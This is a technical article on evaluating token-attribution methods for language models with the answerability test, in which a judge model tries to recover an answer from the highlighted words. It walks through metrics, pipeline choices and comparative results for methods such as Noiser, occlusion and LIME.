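# Testing whether highlighted words explain a language model's answer: answerability metrics with judge models

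## What the answerability test asks

A large language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. The output doesn't show which parts of the prompt mattered. Attribution methods estimate this by giving each prompt token a score for its contribution to the answer. The many existing methods often give different scores, so researchers need a way to tell good scores from bad ones. One recent proposal is the answerability test, in which the tester shows only the highest-scored words to a second language model and counts how often it gives the same answer as the first. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test together with a new attribution method of the same name.

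### One prompt and three parties

Suppose a language model, called the explained model, completes the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of" with "basketball". The prompt comes from KNOWN, a set of about 1,200 one-word factual completions. An attribution method takes the prompt and the answer and scores each word in the prompt. Sensible scores would probably be high for "LeBron", "James" and "sport" and low for "the" and "of". The tester keeps only the top-scored words, which form the highlight. A second language model that follows instructions, called the judge model, receives only the highlight and has to supply the missing word. If it replies "basketball", the example counts as a success.

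Ghasemi Madani and colleagues write an attribution method as a function:

$$e_T(F_\theta, X, x_T) \rightarrow S_T = [s_0, \dots, s_{T-1}]$$

Here *F* is the explained model (with parameters θ), *X* is the sequence of prompt tokens, and *x_T* is the token the model produced next. A larger *s_i* means that prompt token *i* was more important for producing *x_T*. Each list of scores applies to a single output token, so a ten-token answer has ten lists, and explaining the whole answer requires choosing how to combine them.

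Methods differ in what they count as importance. Some use gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in a token's internal representation would alter the output. Others use attention weights, the weights with which a model combines information from different positions in the text. A third group disturbs the prompt and records what happens to the answer. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, give a score of this third sort that is easy to state. For a prompt *p* and a response *r*, the score of the token at position μ is

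$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p_{-\mu})}$$

where the prompt in the denominator has that one token left unspecified. If hiding "LeBron" makes "basketball" ten times less likely, "LeBron" scores log 10. If hiding "the" changes nothing, "the" scores zero.

The term "highlight" comes from older literature on explaining text classifiers. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, define a highlight as a subset of the input's words, phrases or sentences that explains a prediction. They use the term instead of "rationale", which suggests that the model has human-like intent. The words that human annotators marked as the reason for an answer are still called the "gold rationale".

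### The two usual ways to grade a highlight

One way to evaluate a highlight is to compare it with a gold rationale, the words that human annotators marked as important. In one example from e-SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, the first sentence describes five children playing soccer and the second says that ten children are playing. The correct label is "contradiction", and the annotators marked "five" and "ten". In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) prompted several models to name the important words in such examples themselves. GPT-4 Turbo returned "children" and "ten". Half of its words are in the gold rationale (precision 0.5) and half of the gold rationale is among its words (recall 0.5), so its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.5. Llama-3-8B returned "children" and "playing",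 which scores zero.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked reasons. F1 on single words is one of its several overlap measures. For phrases, it also counts a partial match if the words common to the two spans make up more than half of the words in either. For raw scores not yet cut into a highlight, it uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method ranks the human-marked words above the others.

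Overlap figures need a baseline. On e-SNLI, GPT-4 Turbo reached an F1 of 52.5 when the prompt specified how many words to name, while randomly chosen words reached 26.5. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, random words reached 33.9, higher than every method Fayyaz and colleagues tried on Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning. These models are now old, but chance overlap does not depend on the model. It is high when annotators mark a large part of a short text.

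The other way is to ask people to rate the highlights, which takes time and costs more than the first. To compare five explanation methods on two datasets, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, trained 32 undergraduates with some coursework in computer science or statistics, screened them for understanding, paid them 15 dollars an hour and collected a little over 2,100 responses. The students also rated how well each explanation revealed the reasons for the model's behaviour, but these ratings did not appear to predict how much an explanation helped them anticipate that behaviour. Collecting ratings has not become much easier since. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), which studied how added arguments change people's ratings of answers and did not involve highlights, collected 15 new judgments for each question-and-answer pair, also at 15 dollars an hour.

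For language models, both kinds of grade are often missing. The highlight datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović list mostly cover classification and reading comprehension, with tasks such as detecting sentiment or hate speech and checking a claim against a text. In each, people marked the reasons for a correct label that was known in advance. A language model asked to continue a biography has no fixed set of labels to choose from, and an annotator cannot mark the reasons for a sentence before the model has written it. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), which extends attribution to summaries and free-form answers, describes two further difficulties: long inputs and model runs that need a lot of computation. Even multiple-choice questions can lack word-level references. For its word-level test, *RoPE-LIME* (2026) relied on a hand-labelled subset of MMLU, a large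 collection of exam questions. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain that there are plenty of techniques for scoring input tokens but no standardized, rigorous protocol for evaluating them.

### Convincing and faithful are different properties

Even if we could afford a gold rationale for every prompt, those rationales might not explain the model's answers. Annotators record why a person would give an answer, and a model may have reached the same answer by another route. Sloppy annotation doesn't cause this problem. In ERASER, annotators agreed with each other fairly well wherever DeYoung and colleagues could measure it, with Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) ranging from about 0.62 to 0.85.

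Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness with definitions that the field has largely adopted. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They warn against using human judgment to evaluate faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude gold labels, because a wrong answer needs explaining as much as a right one. If the explained model had completed the LeBron James prompt with "football", a human account of why the answer is "basketball" would not explain the model's answer.

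Highlights can help users make better decisions without reflecting how the model works. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the model worked. People can also give convincing explanations of their own choices that don't reflect how they made them. The position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which participants gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had covertly manipulated.

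To measure faithfulness without human opinion, researchers go back to the explained model and change its input. DeYoung and colleagues define two quantities. Let *m(x)_j* be the probability that model *m* assigns to its answer *j* on the full input *x*, and let *r* be the highlight. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the answer's probability when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. For example, if the explained model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.90 on the full prompt, 0.10 on "professionally plays the of", and 0.80 on "LeBron James sport", comprehensiveness is 0.80 and sufficiency is 0.10. Both are good results, although the name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means that the highlight is sufficient. DeYoung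 and colleagues average each measure over highlights of several sizes, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%, to avoid depending on one arbitrary cut-off.

Their results for movie reviews show that a method can do better on one of the two properties and worse on the other. They scored the same classifier's inputs with attention weights and with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single input. Attention agreed better with the human-marked words (0.417 against 0.280 for the area under the precision-recall curve, with random scores at 0.259). LIME did better on comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129. Ranking the methods by human agreement alone would therefore favour attention, even though its top words mattered less to the classifier.

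### Explanations as an aid to prediction

Answerability owes most to a third tradition. Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and an explanation is good in this sense if it improves those predictions. They ran two kinds of test, both adapted from proposals by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they receive an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of the input. In forward simulation, an explanation of the test input could reveal the output, so Hase and Bansal showed explanations for one set of examples and tested people on another. They compared each person's accuracy before and after seeing the explanations. Most explanations helped little, though LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage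 points on a table of census records. No method produced a statistically significant gain on movie reviews.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, allowed a machine to take the person's place. In their setup a classifier makes a prediction, an explainer picks some words from the input, and a "layperson" who receives those words must recover the prediction. The score is the communication success rate:

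$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n))) \right]$$

where *C* is the classifier, *E* the explainer, *L* the layperson, and the bracket is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they do not. Replace the classifier with a language model and the layperson with an instructed one, and this is very nearly the answerability test. One difference matters a good deal. Treviso and Martins mostly used a simple linear model as their machine layperson, and did so deliberately, because a more powerful one "could potentially do well even with bad explanations". An instructed language model is a much more powerful layperson.

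Researchers have since used judge models for counterfactual simulation as well. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage, first without and then with an explanation of their answer to a first question. They scored each type of explanation by how much it improved the judge's accuracy. Naming the single top-scored word changed exact-match accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, while naming the top-scored sentence added 10 to 17 points. A highlighted word can therefore be of little use for predicting how a model will answer another question. The answerability test is easier because the judge has to recover the answer to the same prompt the words came from.

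### The question, and what its authors use it for

The question can now take a precise form. Let *M* be the explained model, *J* the judge model, *x* a prompt, and *h_k(x)* the highlight made of the top *k* percent of its words. For each prompt the tester checks whether

$$J(h_k(x)) = M(x)$$

and the answerability rate is the share of prompts for which this holds. Sufficiency starts from the same highlight and returns it to *M*. Answerability sends it to *J*, a different reader with different training and its own store of facts. The two can therefore part ways. The explained model might keep its answer on a handful of words that would mean nothing to anyone else, and the judge might get "basketball" from "LeBron" alone whether or not the explained model could. There is a difference of scale too: sufficiency is a change in probability, and a judge's reply to one prompt is right or wrong.

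In their experiments on KNOWN, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues kept only the prompts that the explained model completed correctly, so its answer always matched the true answer. Their results therefore do not show how the test behaves when the explained model is wrong, which is the case Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind when they objected to gold labels.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues introduce answerability as "a new plausibility metric" and an alternative to human plausibility judgments. In their conclusion, they recommend it for cases where neither gold rationales nor human evaluation is available. They measure faithfulness separately, with softened versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that mask parts of each token's representation in proportion to its score. Answerability is easy to confuse with sufficiency because they also describe it as checking whether the top-scored words "suffice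 to recover the predicted output". Plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense concerns what convinces people, but the judge is a language model, and Ghasemi Madani and colleagues did not compare its replies with human ratings of the same highlights.

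## Running the test, from prompt to judge's reply

Each step of the answerability test involves choices, some of which can change which words the judge receives or whether its reply counts as a success. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues have published their code with a README, an instruction file that lists the main settings. Neither the README nor their paper specifies everything a tester would need to decide, such as the order in which the judge receives the words. As of August 2026, the README cited the April 2025 preprint and no later version.

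### Selecting the prompts

KNOWN has 1,208 prompts and comes from 2022 research on where GPT models store facts. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues ran it on six small open-weight models from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the prompts it completed with the right word. The LeBron James prompt, for example, stays in a model's set only if the model continues it with "basketball".

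Qwen2-0.5B got 661 prompts right (55%) and Llama-3-8B got 875 (72%), with the other four models between 774 and 830.

Each explained model therefore has its own set of prompts. This doesn't affect comparisons of attribution methods on one model, since every method scores the same prompts, but it can skew comparisons between explained models. The facts that Qwen2-0.5B gets right may be better known on average than those Llama-3-8B gets right, and a judge may find well-known facts easier to guess. A tester comparing explained models should use only the prompts that all of them complete correctly.

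The filter can also leave few examples. LongRA, another dataset in the same study, has prompts with a distracting passage in the middle, and each of the six models completed only 140 to 209 of its 573 prompts correctly. The answerability script accepts both LongRA and KNOWN, but the published tables of answerability rates and scores cover only KNOWN.

### Scoring the tokens

For each prompt, the tester next runs an attribution method on the explained model's answer. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared ten methods, running most of them through Inseq, an open-source library for attributing the outputs of text-generating models.

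Occlusion is the simplest method. It removes one token, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the answer falls. Suppose the model being explained gives "basketball" a probability of 0.90 on the full prompt. (This number and all later scores for this prompt are invented.) If the probability is 0.69 without "James", then "James" scores 0.21. If it rises to 0.96 without "professionally", that word scores −0.06.

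Occlusion needs one extra run of the model per token, which takes a lot of compute for long inputs. It can also underrate words that duplicate each other. If either "LeBron" or "James" is enough for the model to identify the player, removing one changes little, and both get low scores. LIME partly avoids this problem by hiding random groups of tokens many times. Its linear model then predicts the answer's probability from which tokens were present, and each token's weight in that model is its score. LIME can take less compute than occlusion on long inputs, depending on how many groups it samples. In *RoPE-LIME*, the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

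Input-times-gradient works from the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. It computes how fast the output would change with each number, multiplies each rate by the number itself and adds up the results. This gives a rough estimate of what would happen if the embedding shrank to zero, but the estimate uses only the slope at the actual input. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a reference input *x′* to the actual input *x*. For the *j*-th number in the input, the attribution is

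$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_j} \, d\alpha$$

and a token's score combines the attributions of all the numbers in its embedding. Here *F* stands for the output to explain, such as the probability of "basketball".

The tester has to pick the reference, and the choice can change the attributions a lot. *XU-RS* (2026) applies the method to a synthetic medical question in which a test result eight tokens long separates two plausible answers. When the reference was the same question without the test result, those eight tokens received 52.59% of the total attribution magnitude. Every token with the same embedding in both versions received zero, because *x_j* − *x′_j* is zero for each of its numbers. The paper therefore treats the large share as the result of a different attribution task, not as evidence that the method found the clue better.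 In an answerability test, "integrated gradients" is an incomplete description of the method unless the tester also reports the reference.

Attention-based methods use weights that the model already computes. One version takes them from the last layer, and another, called rollout, combines them recursively across all layers. The remaining methods compared were SHAP, DeepLIFT, a sequential variant of integrated gradients, and Noiser itself.

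Gradients and attention weights are available only to someone who can run the explained model directly. If a model is available only through an API, the tester can still hide words and watch the output, provided the API returns probabilities or the tester can estimate them from repeated answers. The tester can also compute the scores on an open model that stands in for the closed one, as *RoPE-LIME* does. The highlight then depends on how similar the two models are.

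### How Noiser computes its scores

Deleting a token may leave a sentence unlike anything in the model's training data. If the answer changes, part of the change may come from the oddness of the sentence rather than the loss of the word. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues designed Noiser to reduce this problem. It keeps all the tokens and adds random noise to the embedding of one token at a time. The main difficulty is deciding how much noise to add.

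For token *i* with embedding *x_i*, Noiser draws a vector *n* of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and replaces the embedding with

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \lambda n$$

where λ is the scale of the noise. (The paper writes *k* for this scale, which has nothing to do with the retained share.) A binary search then finds the largest λ at which the model still gives its original answer. Suppose the search for "Bron", the second piece of "LeBron", starts between 0 and 1. At 0.5 the model stops answering "basketball", so the search tries 0.25. There the answer holds, so it tries 0.375, and it continues to halve the interval until the limit is precise enough.

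Noiser repeats the search for every token and takes the smallest of the limits:

$$\lambda_{\min} = \min_i \lambda_i$$

It then adds noise of this one scale to each token in turn. The score is the resulting drop in the probability of the answer:

$$s_i = \Pr(x_T \mid X) - \Pr(x_T \mid X_{i,\lambda_{\min}})$$

where the second prompt is the original with noise on token *i* only. If the limits are 0.2 for "Bron", 0.4 for "James" and 0.9 for "the", Noiser uses 0.2 for all of them. Noise of that size on "Bron" might halve the probability of "basketball" from 0.90 to 0.45, for a score of 0.45. On "the" it might lower the probability to 0.89, for a score of 0.01.

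A shared noise scale keeps the difference in importance between "Bron" and "the" visible. If each token had noise at its own limit, the noise on every token would push the model to the point where "basketball" is about to stop being the top answer, and "the" could look nearly as important as "Bron". Ghasemi Madani and colleagues give another reason for using the minimum, which is that it is the only setting they tried that guarantees an unchanged answer. Strictly, the guarantee requires that a model which tolerates a certain amount of noise also tolerates any smaller amount. Binary search assumes this, though a neural network need not behave that way.

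They compared the settings on KNOWN using a faithfulness score, the sum of their softened versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Averaged over the six models, the score was 1.81 with the smallest limit, 1.17 with each token's own limit and 1.09 with the largest limit applied to every token. A fixed scale that needs no search scored 1.72 and did better than the smallest limit on both Gemma models. This scale is one divided by the expected length of the noise vector, which is about √*d* for an embedding of *d* numbers. For 1,024 numbers, the length is about 32 and the scale is about 0.03.

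These figures call for some caution because the softened measures mask each token's embedding by an amount that depends on the size of its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that methods with larger average scores may keep more words in such a test and get better results for that reason alone. The same could apply to comprehensiveness, where larger scores cause more deletion. Changing the noise scale can change the size of the scores, so some of the gap between 1.81 and 1.09 may come from score size rather than from how well each setting ranks the tokens.

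The search also requires more model runs. For a prompt of eight tokens and ten search steps per token, Noiser needs 80 runs to find the limits and eight more to compute the scores, while occlusion needs eight. Both also need the original run on the full prompt. Using the fixed scale avoids the 80 search runs. Because the noise is random, scores can change when the method is repeated, so a tester should fix the random seed or average over several draws.

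### From token scores to a highlight

Attribution methods score tokens, while a reader would expect to see words. Suppose that the explained model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "LeBron" into "Le" and "Bron" and leaves the other six words whole. Invented occlusion scores for the prompt could then look like this:

| Word | Token scores | Word score (sum) | Rank by signed score | Rank by magnitude |
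|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron | 0.02 ("Le"), 0.40 ("Bron") | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| James | 0.21 | 0.21 | 2 | 2 |
| professionally | −0.06 | −0.06 | 7 | 4 |
| plays | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4 | 5 |
| the | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5 (tie) | 6 (tie) |
| sport | 0.17 | 0.17 | 3 | 3 |
| of | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5 (tie) | 6 (tie) |

In the table, the score for "LeBron" is the sum of the scores for "Le" and "Bron". Summing favours rare names and long words, which tokenizers tend to split into many pieces. Averaging would give "LeBron" 0.21, level with "James", because the uninformative "Le" lowers the average. Taking the larger of the two scores would give 0.40. "LeBron" stays in the top half under all three rules, but the choice of rule could move a word near the cut-off in or out.

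A tester could also skip this step and rank the tokens directly. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues describe their cut in terms of tokens but tell the judge that it will see words, and the README has no setting for combining sub-word scores. In the example, the top half of the eight tokens is "Bron", "James", "sport" and "plays", so the judge would receive "Bron" without "Le". A strong model can probably still identify the player, but it may not recognize a rarer name with a piece missing. It is safer to combine the scores first and show only whole words. Many tokenizers also put a special marker at the start of each prompt, which the tester should remove before ranking so that it doesn't take the place of a word.

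The test also needs a rule for ranking words with negative scores. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests attributions for models that take both images and text, ranks tokens by the magnitude of their scores and ignores the sign. That is reasonable for finding tokens that influence the output in either direction. In an answerability test, the judge has to recover the answer, so it makes more sense to keep the words that support it. In the table, "professionally" ranks fourth by magnitude, although the model was more confident without it. By signed score, it ranks last and "plays" ranks fourth. Some methods never produce negative scores, because they score each token by the length of its gradient.

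Words often have tied scores, because occlusion gives the same score to all words whose removal changes nothing, and integrated gradients gives zero to all tokens that match the reference input. If the cut-off falls among tied words, the result can depend on how the sorting code orders them, such as whether it puts earlier words first. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) handles a related problem by counting a method's top sentence as correct if its reference score is at least the second-highest distinct score, so several tied sentences can qualify. An answerability test could similarly keep every word tied at the cut-off, but the highlight would then sometimes exceed the intended size. Breaking ties at random and repeating the test keeps the size fixed.

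The README's default is to retain 50% of the prompt's words. Half of the seven words in the LeBron James prompt is 3.5, so the tester must keep either three words (43% of the prompt) or four (57%). Rounding down keeps "LeBron", "James" and "sport", and rounding up adds "plays". The choice of rounding function can also matter, since Python's standard one rounds halves to the nearest even number, turning 3.5 into 4 but 2.5 into 2. Rounding would not noticeably affect a thousand-word prompt, but the prompts in KNOWN are short, and one additional word can be enough to indicate what kind of answer the judge should give.

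Because every method keeps the same share of words, a method cannot improve its result by giving high scores to everything. Only the ranking of the words by score determines the highlight, so dividing all the scores in a prompt by their total (or by any other positive number) changes nothing at this stage. The README lists a normalization option for importance scores, to be set only for Noiser. Normalization can matter for the answerability score, which uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

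### Asking the judge

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-Turbo, an instruction-following model with 70 billion parameters, as the judge. Their script calls it through an API with a key from the hosting company Together AI. The judge is about eight times as large as the biggest of the six models whose answers were being explained, and it belongs to the same Llama family as two of them.

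The instructions tell the judge that it will see a set of words from a completion prompt, but not the prompt itself. The judge must return the one word most likely to complete the prompt, without an explanation. In the LeBron James example, it would receive the words "LeBron", "James" and "sport", and have to infer what the missing sentence was about and how it ended. This is easy with those three words. If "plays" replaces "sport", "basketball" is still the likely answer, but the judge could also answer "forward" or "Lakers".

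This task differs from a sufficiency test in both the model that reads the words and the input it gets. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which also uses KNOWN, runs a sufficiency test by replacing the embeddings of all but the top-scored tokens with zeros. The explained model then predicts the next token from what is left. Because the zeros still occupy positions, the remaining tokens keep their original places in the text. In the answerability test, the judge gets a collection of words with no gaps where the others were removed.

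The tester therefore has to choose how to order the words. If the tester lists them as they appeared in the prompt, names and short phrases stay together. If the tester sorts them by score, "New" and "York" may end up apart, and the judge also learns which word the attribution method ranked first. Original order is probably the better default. The tester could also mark each gap with dots, but this would give the judge extra information about the shape of the sentence. Capital letters also give the judge a little extra information, since they show which words are names or which one opened the sentence. These choices need to be the same for every attribution method.

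If a highlight includes "capital" at two positions, the judge might see the word twice, or only once if the highlight is treated as a mathematical set, which contains each item once. Dropping the duplicates would leave some highlights with fewer words than the retained share implies. This hardly matters for seven-word prompts, but repeated words become more common as prompts get longer.

The judge's reply also depends on the decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while random sampling may produce "basketball" once and "football" the next time for the same three words. The README's options don't include temperature, which controls this randomness. A tester should use greedy decoding or ask several times and report how often the reply changes. Hosted models can still give slightly different replies under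 greedy decoding, and a company may update or withdraw the model, so it helps to save every reply with the model's exact name and the date.

The README describes a setting for the maximum number of new tokens, which is one by default and ten for a dataset of longer texts. The faithfulness script has the same setting but involves no judge, so the setting presumably controls how much the explained model writes. One token is enough for "basketball" if the tokenizer has a single token for it, but many other answers take more than one, which is a problem when the tester compares the two models' replies.

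### Deciding whether the reply matches

In the strictest version of the test, the judge's single reply has to match the explained model's answer. Many tokenizers store the space before a word as part of the token, so the explained model may output " basketball" with a leading space, while the judge may reply "Basketball." with a capital letter and a full stop. A raw string comparison would count these as different answers. For their counterfactual questions, Hong and Roth normalized the judge's prediction and the model's answer before checking for an exact match. They also reported F1 on the tokens that the two answers share, which gives partial credit for longer answers. For example, "Francisco" against "San Francisco" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. For one-word answers, F1 can only be 0 or 1, so it adds nothing to exact match.

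Sometimes a judge replies with a whole sentence, such as "The answer is basketball", despite being told to give one word. Taking the first word would give "The". Searching the reply for the expected answer would mark it correct, but would also mark "It is not basketball" correct. The simplest policy is to count any reply longer than one word as a failure and to report the number of such replies. A high number would suggest that the judge's instructions need revising.

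Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also report a more lenient version, in which an example counts if the right answer is among the judge's five most probable predictions. Their instructions ask for a single word, so a tester who wants to apply this rule needs another way to get the other guesses, such as reading the probabilities that the judge assigns to different first tokens. Together AI documents how to request the log-probability of a token in the reply and convert it into an ordinary probability, but a ranking would also require the probabilities of tokens the judge did not choose. The ranking would list tokens rather than complete words, and "basketball" and "Basketball" may take up two of the five places. Asking the judge to list five different words avoids this but changes the task, so the result is no longer comparable with a ranking by probability.

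The lenient rule also makes some questions too easy. If the highlight contains only "plays" and "sport", a judge that lists five popular sports will very likely include basketball, even with no information about the player. The rule is more informative when the answer comes from a large category, such as city names.

Exact matching has the opposite fault when two words have the same meaning. If the explained model completes a prompt with "soccer" and the judge replies "football", a strict comparison counts a failure, although a British reader would see the same answer. The tester can list acceptable alternatives before looking at the replies. This works for countries and sports, but it takes time for a large dataset. The tester can also use a third language model to check whether the two answers mean the same thing. The tester should give this model only the original prompt and the two answers,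 because if the highlight were included, the model might judge whether the words were good evidence instead. It will make mistakes, so someone should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

Answers that span several tokens are harder to match. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Jerusalem" into "Jer" and "usalem", and the tester lets the explained model write only one token. Its recorded answer is then "Jer", which doesn't match the judge's correct reply of "Jerusalem". Accepting any word that starts with "Jer" would fix this case but also accept "Jersey". It is better to let the explained model finish the word and then compare whole words. The tester needs the same rule when filtering the prompts at the start, because otherwise a model could pass by writing the first token of the right answer when it would have gone on to complete a different word.

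Completing the word leaves one problem, because each list of attribution scores explains only one token. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) computes its scores for the first answer token, on a dataset where answers average 2.3 tokens. This keeps later parts of the answer from influencing the scores. For "Jerusalem", the first token, "Jer", already determines the city, and the rest may follow almost automatically. The first token is less useful for an answer such as "New York", because "New" could also begin "New Zealand" or "New Delhi". The highlighted words would then explain why the model wrote "New", but the judge would have to recover the whole name.

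## Turning replies into scores, and what the first comparison found

Once the judge has answered every prompt, the tester must reduce thousands of replies to a few numbers to rank the attribution methods. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use a rate, a score and a measure of how many words the judge needs. The best method depends on the measure, with occlusion having the highest rate and Noiser the highest score.

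### The answerability rate

As before, *M* is the explained model, *J* the judge and *h_k(x)* the highlight made of the top *k* percent of a prompt's words. Over the prompts *x_1* to *x_N*, the answerability rate is

$$\text{AR}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[J(h_k(x_n)) = M(x_n)\right]$$

where the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With Qwen2-0.5B as the explained model and Noiser as the attribution method, the judge recovered 55% of 661 answers, or about 364.

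The lenient version replaces the single reply with *J_5*, the set of the judge's five most probable answers:

$$\text{AR}_k^{(5)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[M(x_n) \in J_5(h_k(x_n))\right]$$

If the judge's single reply is always its most probable answer, this rate can't be lower than the ordinary one, and the difference is the share of prompts on which the right answer ranked second to fifth in probability.

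Neither rate depends on the sizes of the attribution scores, only on which words they put in the highlight.

### The minimum retained share

A single cut-off can't separate a method whose top two words are enough from one that needs its whole highlight. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues therefore also shrink the highlight step by step. They start with all the words, remove the least important one, ask the judge again, and continue until the judge gives a wrong answer. The average proportion of the prompt that remains is the minimum retained share. Write *m_n* for the number of words in prompt *n* and *h^(r)* for the highlight made of its top *r* words. Then

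$$\text{MRS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{r_n}{m_n}, \qquad r_n = \min\left\{r : J(h^{(r')}(x_n)) = M(x_n)\ \text{for all}\ r \le r' \le m_n\right\}$$

A lower score is better. The condition "for all" is needed because the search stops at the first wrong answer, even if the judge would have answered correctly with fewer words.

The LeBron James prompt shows how this can mislead. With the invented occlusion scores from the previous section, the search removes "professionally" first, leaving "LeBron James plays the sport of". The judge presumably still answers "basketball". The next two words to remove, "the" and "of", are tied at zero. If the sorting code removes "of" first, the prompt becomes "LeBron James plays the sport", and the most natural next word is "of". This counts as a wrong answer, so the search stops and records six of seven words, or 86%. The judge might well have answered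 "basketball" from "LeBron James sport", which is 43%.

One alternative is to test every size and take the smallest that works. That would avoid the problem with "of", but it would give the judge several chances to be right by luck. Reporting the rate at each size is better than either method because it shows the whole curve and takes no more computation than testing every size once.

The paper doesn't specify whether the recorded proportion is for the last highlight that worked or the first that failed. The formula above assumes the last that worked. For a seven-word prompt, the difference is one word, or 14 percentage points. It is also unclear how to score a prompt if the judge is wrong even when it sees every word. The tester could count such prompts as 100% or leave them out, and should report how many there are.

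Ghasemi Madani and colleagues published the minimum retained shares as a chart without exact figures. Occlusion needed the fewest words overall, with LIME second and Noiser a close third.

### Ten methods on six models

The following table gives the averages over the six explained models on KNOWN, with half of each prompt's words retained.

| Attribution method | Rate | Score | Top-five rate | Top-five score |
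|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 51% | 0.356 | 63% | 0.438 |
| Noiser | 45% | 0.438 | 60% | 0.575 |
| LIME | 39% | 0.278 | 53% | 0.379 |
| Input-times-gradient | 31% | 0.226 | 49% | 0.361 |
| Last-layer attention | 31% | 0.168 | 43% | 0.237 |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 0.206 | 48% | 0.345 |
| SHAP (gradient version) | 22% | 0.150 | 41% | 0.295 |
| Integrated gradients | 20% | 0.139 | 41% | 0.288 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 18% | 0.127 | 35% | 0.247 |
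| Attention rollout | 16% | 0.081 | 30% | 0.160 |

The averages reported for attention rollout contain a small error. Its six individual rates average 14.5% and its six scores average 0.076, but it ranks last with either the reported or the corrected averages.

The three methods with the highest rates all change the input and observe the effect on the output. Occlusion was also the most consistent, with rates between 48% and 54% on every model. Last-layer attention ranged from 10% on Qwen2-1.5B to 48% on Llama-3.2-1B, where it was one point behind occlusion. Testing only the Llama model would have made the two methods look about equally good. The study reports no results for randomly chosen words, so the table ranks the methods but doesn't show how far any of them is above chance.

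Ghasemi Madani and colleagues write in their conclusion that Noiser consistently surpasses existing methods in both faithfulness and answerability rate. Their figures contradict the claim about answerability. Occlusion had a higher rate than Noiser on five of the six models. Last-layer attention also beat Noiser on Llama-3.2-1B (48% against 37%), and LIME beat it by one or two points on both Gemma models. Noiser came first only on Qwen2-0.5B, with 55% against 53% for occlusion. Under the top-five rule, occlusion's average lead over Noiser shrank from six points to three, but it still led on five models. Noiser led only on Gemma-2-2B, with 66% against 64%.

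The abstract makes a weaker claim, that Noiser consistently outperforms other methods in "answerability", without naming the measure. This is nearly true of the score, which was highest for Noiser on every model except Qwen2-1.5B, where occlusion scored 0.422 and Noiser 0.410. The results section is accurate about both measures. It reports that occlusion has the best rate, and argues that Noiser's higher score is desirable because it assigns more weight to the key words. The case for Noiser on answerability therefore depends on whether the score is a good measure.

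### What the answerability score adds

To compute the score, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues aggregate the attribution scores of the highlighted words in the examples that the judge got right. They don't specify whether "aggregate" means a sum or an average, or how they put methods with very different units on a common scale. Dividing each method's published score by its rate gives about 0.97 for Noiser, 0.70 for occlusion, 0.71 for LIME and 0.51 for attention rollout. These ratios look like the share of a prompt's total attribution that falls on the highlighted words. Rollout's 0.51 is about what we'd expect from a method that scores all words almost equally, because half the words then hold half the total.

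So the formula is probably

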